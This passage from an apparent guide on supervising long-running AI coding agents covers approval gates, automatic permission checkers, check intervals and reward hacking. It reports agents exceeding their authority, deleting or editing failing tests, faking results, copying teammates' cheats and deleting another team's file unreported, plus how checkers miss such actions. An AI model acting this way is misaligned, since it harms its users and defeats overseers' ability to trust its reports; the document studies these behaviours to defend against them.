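Some limits hold whatever the agent decides, because the software refuses the action or a person has to carry it out. Others make a mistake smaller or easier to repair. Job C could use all of these:

| Limit | How Job C would use it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | The agent can read the old records and write to the new database, but cannot open the payment details | Wrong values in tables the agent may change |
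| Separate copy | The team rehearses the whole migration on a copy | Orders that arrive during the real run |
| Dry run | The agent lists every change before making any | Effects on other programs, such as billing |
| Staged release | The agent moves 50 accounts, then 500, then the rest | Faults that appear only in rare accounts |
| Tested backup | The team can put the old records back | Invoices and emails that have already gone out |
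| Approval gate | A person approves each stage | Faults the person doesn't think to look for |

Scoped credentials would have made the biggest difference at PocketOS, and a separate copy would have done so at SaaStr. A separate copy is also the simplest protection for Job B, which never needs the live system. Ideally, the team would also delete the payment details from that copy so the agent couldn't open them by mistake. Job C is harder to protect because the agent has to change live records, so the team can narrow its access but not remove it.

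A dry run shows an action's effects before they become permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes several designs for this. In YoloFS, the agent works on a temporary version of the files and sees a summary of what each command changed. A person reviews the accumulated changes before they reach the real files. The paper's own system, Caper, traces what a command does and gives a short report to another model, which judges the command by its effects. The paper reports that Caper led to fewer harmful outcomes than six existing systems on two benchmarks. GoEx, an earlier design, lets actions go ahead and relies on undoing them if a person objects.

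Nobody can undo a sent invoice, so a useful dry run for Job C would include the billing program, with its connection to the mail server switched off. If the program prepares 4,000 invoices for closed accounts, someone can find them in a folder before any are sent.

A staged release limits how many customers a mistake can reach, but only if the first batch contains the accounts that are likely to go wrong. If one account in 20 is closed, a random batch of 50 has about an 8% chance of containing no closed accounts. If one account in 200 has another problem, such as two owners, the chance of missing it is about 78%. The team should therefore choose the first batch by hand and include closed accounts, duplicate customers and unfinished orders.

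Railway's rule since the accident is to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Its 48-hour delay on deletions saves the database from a mistaken deletion and does almost no harm when the deletion is correct. Job C's team can follow the same rule by keeping the old database for a month after the migration.

### Approval fatigue

An approval gate has a person check an action before it happens, but it works badly when it appears too often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people stopped paying attention.

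Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do a coding task. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an owner would, so the rate for careful professionals may well be higher. Those lower stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

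Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team users in August, uses a second model to check some of the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without any check. For most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, a fast filter either allows the action or flags it. The second model reasons about flagged actions before deciding whether to allow them.

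This second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve something. The checker treats the agent's own choices as unauthorized unless the user asked for them. Anthropic designed it to block actions such as searching for other credentials after a login fails, or guessing which item a user meant to delete. It would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent, which was running in a different product.

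In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it would have allowed. Combining the testers' rejections with auto mode would have raised the share blocked by barely half a percentage point. A tired reviewer adds almost nothing to an automatic check, so a person's attention is more useful on a few decisions that the checker can't make.

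Auto mode also let through 17% of the actions in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its authority. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

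Independent results are worse. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Given the users' original requests, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Much of the difference is probably because the commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous, whereas an out-of-scope action can look ordinary. The checkers did better when the request stated what the agent was authorized to do. A written limit can therefore both guide the agent and give the checker something to compare the agent's actions with.

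If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person to take over. If the agent is running without a screen, nobody can answer, so Claude Code ends the run. An overnight job could therefore stop hours before the team finds out. Auto mode also doesn't check file reads, so it wouldn't stop Job B's agent from opening a file that contains payment details.

### Where to put a person

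Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The companies interviewed for *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, combine auto mode with firmer limits. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a health company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

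Checking every action by hand suits a 20-minute session, but Job C could involve thousands of actions, and a reviewer would pay little attention to the hundredth approval prompt. The team would do better with three gates: before the agent changes any live record, after the first 50 accounts, and before billing restarts. At each gate, the reviewer needs evidence, such as a list of closed accounts and the invoices the billing program would send to those accounts.

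An approval also has to apply to exactly what the person saw. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents in companies, gives the example of an agent permitted to take a test machine out of service. If the system checks only that the permission is genuine, the agent can use it on a live database machine instead. Two agents might also use the same permission at once. KedgeFlow ties each permission to one action, one target and one set of parameters. If the outcome is unknown, it treats the permission as used, so a lost reply doesn't lead to a second attempt. That rule would suit Job C, where an agent that retried a batch after a dropped connection might create every customer in it twice.

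### A tested backup for Job C

Without a backup, each gap in Job C carried a 5% chance of a $100,000 loss on top of $600 of rework. Suppose the team spends one hour making a backup and testing that it works, and this cuts the chance of the large loss from 5% to 0.5%. The average loss per gap falls to

$$L = \$600 + 0.005 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1{,}100$$

and the best planning time becomes

$$p^* = \frac{\ln(0.5 \times 2 \times 1{,}100 / 100)}{0.5} \approx 4.8 \text{ hours}$$

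The planning costs $480, the backup costs $100 and the expected loss from the remaining gaps is $200. The total is about $780, compared with about $1,005 for planning alone, and the team is safer even though it spends less time preparing.

| Preparation | Planning time | Total expected cost | Chance of the $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 8.1 hours | $1,005 | 1 in 560 |
| Tested backup, less planning | 4.8 hours | $780 | 1 in 1,100 |
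| Tested backup, same planning | 8.1 hours | $944 | 1 in 5,600 |

A small firm that couldn't survive the loss should choose the option in the last row, which costs $164 more than the cheapest option but makes the disaster about a fifth as likely. The backup would still pay for itself if it took three hours instead of one.

The assumed tenfold reduction depends on the backup working and being out of reach of the agent's credentials. If the backup failed half the time, the average chance of the large loss would be 2.75% per gap and the total cost would be about $1,002, so the hour spent on it would save only $3. A test involves restoring the records to a separate machine, checking them against the originals and timing the process. If the agent's credentials did reach the backup, one command could delete both the records and the backup.

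The second condition is that the team restores the records before anyone acts on them. The team should therefore pause billing before the migration starts and restart it only after a person has looked at the closed accounts. It should also save each new order in a separate log, so restoring last night's records doesn't erase this morning's sales.

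## How to check and correct a long run

A backup helps only once someone notices a problem. During an unattended run, noticing depends on checks, many of which the agent can run itself. Good checks can also reduce the planning a job needs, because a team that can quickly see what is wrong with a first attempt may do better to run the job again than to plan it for longer.

### When a second attempt beats a better plan

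Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of doing a job properly from a quick description, and planning would raise that to 80%. If the team repeats the job until it succeeds, planning cuts the average number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25. The savings depend on the cost of an attempt. An afternoon attempt at only Job B's search page might cost $30, including someone's time to try the page. Planning then saves $37.50, which pays for about 22 minutes of work at $100 an hour. A failed overnight build costs $600, so the same improvement saves $750, which pays for more than seven hours of planning.

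Even when attempts take little time or money, the team has to be able to tell quickly and reliably whether one succeeded, or it will accept a bad one. It must also be able to discard a failed attempt, which it can't do with Job C, the live migration, except in rehearsals on a copy.

The calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is often false. If nobody has told the agent that status 7 means a closed account, it will probably misinterpret that status on every attempt. A second attempt usually does better because people learned something from the first and added it to the specification.

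A team should first spend its planning time on gaps in the specification that staff wouldn't spot by looking at the page, such as a missing ban on opening the payment details. Gaps they would spot, such as a missing search by delivery address, can be left until staff review the first attempt.

### Four long projects

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In the first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. A later version removed the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

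Cursor then divided the work. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each new cycle started fresh, but some agents still ran far too long. Lin does not report the cost or any measure of how well the browser displays real websites.

In another Cursor experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving the company's own program from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests but, in Lin's words, "still needs careful review". At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 23 working weeks to review all the changes.

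Anthropic's example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents worked on it for two weeks, in and before February 2026, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. The short brief required the agents to write a compiler from scratch that could handle the same code as GCC (an established compiler), support several kinds of processor and compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini made a few design decisions and left the rest to the agents. Whenever an agent finished a session, a loop started a new one.

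The agents wrote 100,000 lines, and the compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build Linux. But it relied on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents couldn't make their own code small enough. The programs it produced also ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations switched off. According to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates coding.

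Carlini had used the same project to test earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 could build a compiler that passed large test suites, but the compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 could build one that compiled such projects, so the better model got much further with a brief that left most of the design open.

Osmani describes a smaller case, in which Opus 4.6 took a few days to write a physics program called a Boltzmann solver. The solver's results differed by less than 1% from those of CLASS, an existing program for the same purpose.

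| Project | What people wrote | Time and scale | Main check | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | A goal, and prompts refined by extensive trials | About a week, over 1 million lines | A judge agent after each cycle | Some agents ran far too long |
| C compiler | A short list of requirements | Two weeks, about $20,000 | Test suites and GCC | Needs GCC for one step, and produces slow programs |
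| Physics solver | A plan that the agent revised | A few days | An existing program, CLASS | None reported |
| Choi's design tool | A detailed specification with "done when" checks | 25 hours, 13 million tokens | Tests after every milestone | Not ready for production use |

The company that made the agent or the model reported each of these results, so failed projects are probably missing. The comparison is still useful. Carlini could write a short brief because the C test suites and GCC already defined correct behavior in great detail. Choi had no existing design tool to copy and wrote the specification by hand.

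### Turning success criteria into checks

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the agents' surroundings, because an agent will solve whatever problem the tests pose, including the wrong one. For Job B, the team could turn its criteria into checks like these:

| What the specification requires | How to check it |
|---|---|
| 200 test searches find the right customer within two seconds | A script the agent runs after every milestone |
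| Two people can't overwrite each other's edits unnoticed | A test that opens one record twice and saves both versions |
| The monthly report keeps its format | A comparison with the old program's report on the same data |
| The agent never opens the payment details | The database's access log, which the agent can't edit |
| A new employee can use the service without training | A new employee tries it in the morning |

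Tests written for people can work poorly for agents. Carlini limited the tests' output to a few lines, since thousands of lines would fill the model's context, and put each error on a single line that the agent could find by searching. Because agents had no sense of time and would run tests for hours, Carlini also added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could tell whether a change had broken something, and samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

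Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks that stopped agents from adding changes that broke existing code. Choi's rule of fixing failures before moving on served the same purpose.

An existing program can serve as a reference. Carlini's agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the finished kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, recompiling some of those files with GCC could narrow the search. Agents could then work on different faults at the same time. Job B's team has a reference too, because the old customer program can run the same searches on the same copy of the data. The team would need to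 list the deliberate differences first, or the agent might reproduce the old program's faults.

For qualities that no script can measure, a second agent can compare the work with the specification. Anthropic advises having Claude Fable 5 do this at set intervals, using verifier agents that start with a fresh context. It says they tend to do better than an agent criticizing its own work, but gives no figures. A verifier doesn't entirely remove the bias toward a model's own work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A team should therefore ask the verifier for evidence, such as a search that fails, rather than a grade.

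Anthropic recommends telling the agent to check every claim in a progress report against a tool result from the session. In its tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

### Patching, restarting and parallel attempts

When a check fails, the simplest response is to have the agent patch the fault. That works when the fault is local. If a wrong assumption shaped the whole design, patches tend to leave traces of it throughout the code, and restarting with a better specification may take less work. The team can keep its tests and whatever it learned when it restarts.

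| What the check finds in Job B | Response |
|---|---|
| A button has the wrong label | Patch it |
| The search page worked at 1 a.m. but not at 2 a.m. | Return to the 1 a.m. version and continue from there |
| The design allows one address per customer, but many have three | Correct the specification and start again |
| Nobody knows which of three search methods will be fast enough | Build all three and time them |

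Returning to a version that passed its checks may also make the remaining work easier. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of sums in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the same task continued to step 48. When Zhao gave it steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to about that of a fresh 24-step task.

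The longer tasks were harder mostly because their prompts contained longer lists of numbers, although on a second model the lists explained only about half of the difficulty. These were arithmetic exercises, so the effect sizes won't carry over to building software. But the results support giving each session one part of the job, with only the material it needs and a starting point that somebody has verified.

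A fresh session can also protect an agent from bad examples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found, in experiments with 20,111 agents, that most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected" in the shared record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions). If an agent fakes a test result in Job B, the team should therefore remove the fake from the files and restart in a clean session. Leaving the fake in place with a note not to repeat it might not be enough.

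Running several attempts at once saves time, but the extra attempts help less than they seem to because attempts at the same task often have the same result. If three attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. However, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. If each attempt at the remaining tasks had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce a success on only 62.5% of all the tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Parallel attempts are more useful if they differ, for example in design or model.

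Choosing between several attempts also requires a reliable check. Suppose a check accepts every correct attempt and one in ten wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 9% of those it accepts will be wrong. On a harder job where only a tenth are correct, 47% will be wrong. Repeating a difficult job until an attempt passes can therefore produce a wrong result that the check failed to catch.

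### The half-life model

To decide how often to check, a team needs some idea of when agents go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the half-life, the same as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, all of which have to go right, and that agents rarely recover from an earlier mistake.

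The model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. But it predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall as a task goes on. For every model, the best fit had a falling risk, so an agent that survived the early part of a task seemed less likely to fail later. This pattern was even stronger in people. Ord was persuaded by these results to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

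Zhao showed that this evidence can't settle the question. METR's tasks vary in difficulty as well as length, and the long tasks that agents complete tend to be easy for their length. This can make the risk appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. When Zhao simulated data with a constant risk, the Weibull fit still showed a steep decline. METR's repeated runs of the same tasks gave no evidence of a decline. For some leading models, they suggested a rising risk, but only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which was not true in Zhao's experiments with sums.

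The choice of curve matters most when work must be highly reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's curve with the slope used earlier gives a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. The half-life model gives 35 minutes, and a Weibull curve with a typical shape for AI agents gives two minutes. Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain". The half-life model is still a reasonable starting point for timing checks, because it assumes the risk of failure stays constant over time.

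### How often to check

Engineers faced a similar problem with long computer calculations, which a crash could wipe out. Saving the state too often wasted time, but saving it too rarely meant repeating a lot of work after a crash. Young's rule, from 1974, finds the best interval between saves, and a team can use it to decide how often to check an agent.

Let a check cost as much as *C* hours of the agent's work, and let *M* be the average time before the agent makes a mistake that spoils what follows. With a check every *T* hours, checking costs *C*/*T* per hour of work. A mistake occurs every *M* hours on average, and the agent then works for about *T*/2 hours before the next check exposes it. The total waste per hour is

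$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{2CM}, \qquad M = \frac{h}{\ln 2}$$

In Job B, a 12-hour night is worth $600, or $50 for each hour of the agent's work. A colleague's half-hour review also costs $50, so *C* is 1. If *h* is 8 hours, *M* is about 11.5 hours and the best interval between checks is about 4.8 hours. If *h* is 32 hours, the best interval is about 9.6 hours. Quadrupling *h* only doubles the time between checks, but it also halves the waste, from 42% of the working time to 21%.

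Cheaper checks should run more often:

| Check | Cost in agent time | Interval if *h* = 8 hours | Interval if *h* = 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | 1 minute | 37 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Verifier agent | 15 minutes | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Colleague, during the day | 1 hour | 4.8 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Colleague, woken at night | 4 hours | 9.6 hours | 19.2 hours |

Doubling or halving the interval raises the waste by only a quarter, so a rough figure is good enough. For Job B, the agent could run its tests about every 40 minutes and call a verifier every two or three hours. It would probably be worth having a colleague look at the run at ten in the evening, before everyone goes to bed, but hardly worth waking one later.

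The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **Each check finds every mistake.** A test that catches only a quarter of them should run half as often, and the team needs other checks for the rest.
- **The team can keep everything the agent did before the mistake.** This requires the agent to save its work in small steps. If the team has to go back to the last check instead, the best interval is √(*CM*), or 3.4 hours when *h* is 8.
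- **The risk is constant.** If it falls as Hamilton's fits suggest, an agent with a half-life of 8 hours could have an 18% chance of failing in the first hour instead of 8%, so an early look would be worth more.
- **Mistakes are reversible.** In Job C, the team should check before each irreversible stage, whatever the clock says.
- **The interval is much shorter than *M*.** Otherwise the formula gives intervals that are somewhat too long.

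The half-life must also be converted from human time to the agent's running time. METR measures horizons by how long a task would take a person, so if an agent works five times as fast as a person, a horizon of 40 hours corresponds to 8 hours of running. Even 8 hours is probably too long for ordinary work, because the 46% success rate at OpenAI on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a half-life of about 2.7 human hours.

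A team can get a better figure from its own records. If a share *p* of its runs of length *t* passed a careful review, then

$$h = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For example, if 12 of 20 eight-hour runs passed, *h* is about 11 hours. Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record whether each run is still correct at fixed points. A team that did the same would learn whether its agents usually go wrong early or late, and could move its checks accordingly.

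Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that as people gained experience with its agents, they approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted more often. They may have learned to recognize trouble, though they may also have taken on harder jobs, where agents need more correction. Someone has to be watching to interrupt an agent, so an overnight run needs automatic checks that can stop it when a person would have interrupted.

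### Checks that pass when the work is wrong

An agent can satisfy a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. For Job B, it could store the right answers to the 200 test searches and return them on request. This is called reward hacking, and models differ widely in how often they do it.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, although the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%.

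Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it, but a check of the free space would still have passed.

These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan built to measure cheating, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a customer service program. But even at a low rate, the risk grows over repeated runs. An agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs has a 57% chance of cheating at least once in 20 runs, and one that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 15% chance.

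An agent's instructions and the behavior of other agents also affect whether it cheats. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A single cheat is therefore a greater risk in projects like Cursor's and Carlini's, where many agents read one another's code, than when an agent works alone.

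Work can also pass a test without any cheating and still fall short, because a test measures only part of what people want. Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. No automatic test for Job B would reveal weaknesses like these, so somebody has to read or use the result.

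Several precautions make cheating harder. Osmani describes an Anthropic harness whose prompt forbids the agent from removing or editing tests, since agents often delete a failing test so that the suite passes. Storing the tests where the agent can't change them is safer than a written rule. Developers can also state in the specification that the tests cover only a sample of what the service must do.

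The team should keep some tests hidden as well. If it writes 50 more searches and runs them only in the morning, an agent that stored the answers to the first 200 will fail most of them. They also have a 92% chance of exposing an unintentional bug that affects one search in 20. Once the agent has seen these searches, the team needs new ones for the next run.

A team can also plant a shortcut to check whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to ordinary programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Job B's team could add a file named "expected results" that contains a few wrong answers to the project, and tell the agent not to use it. If those wrong answers appear on the search page, the team should distrust everything else the agent reported that night.
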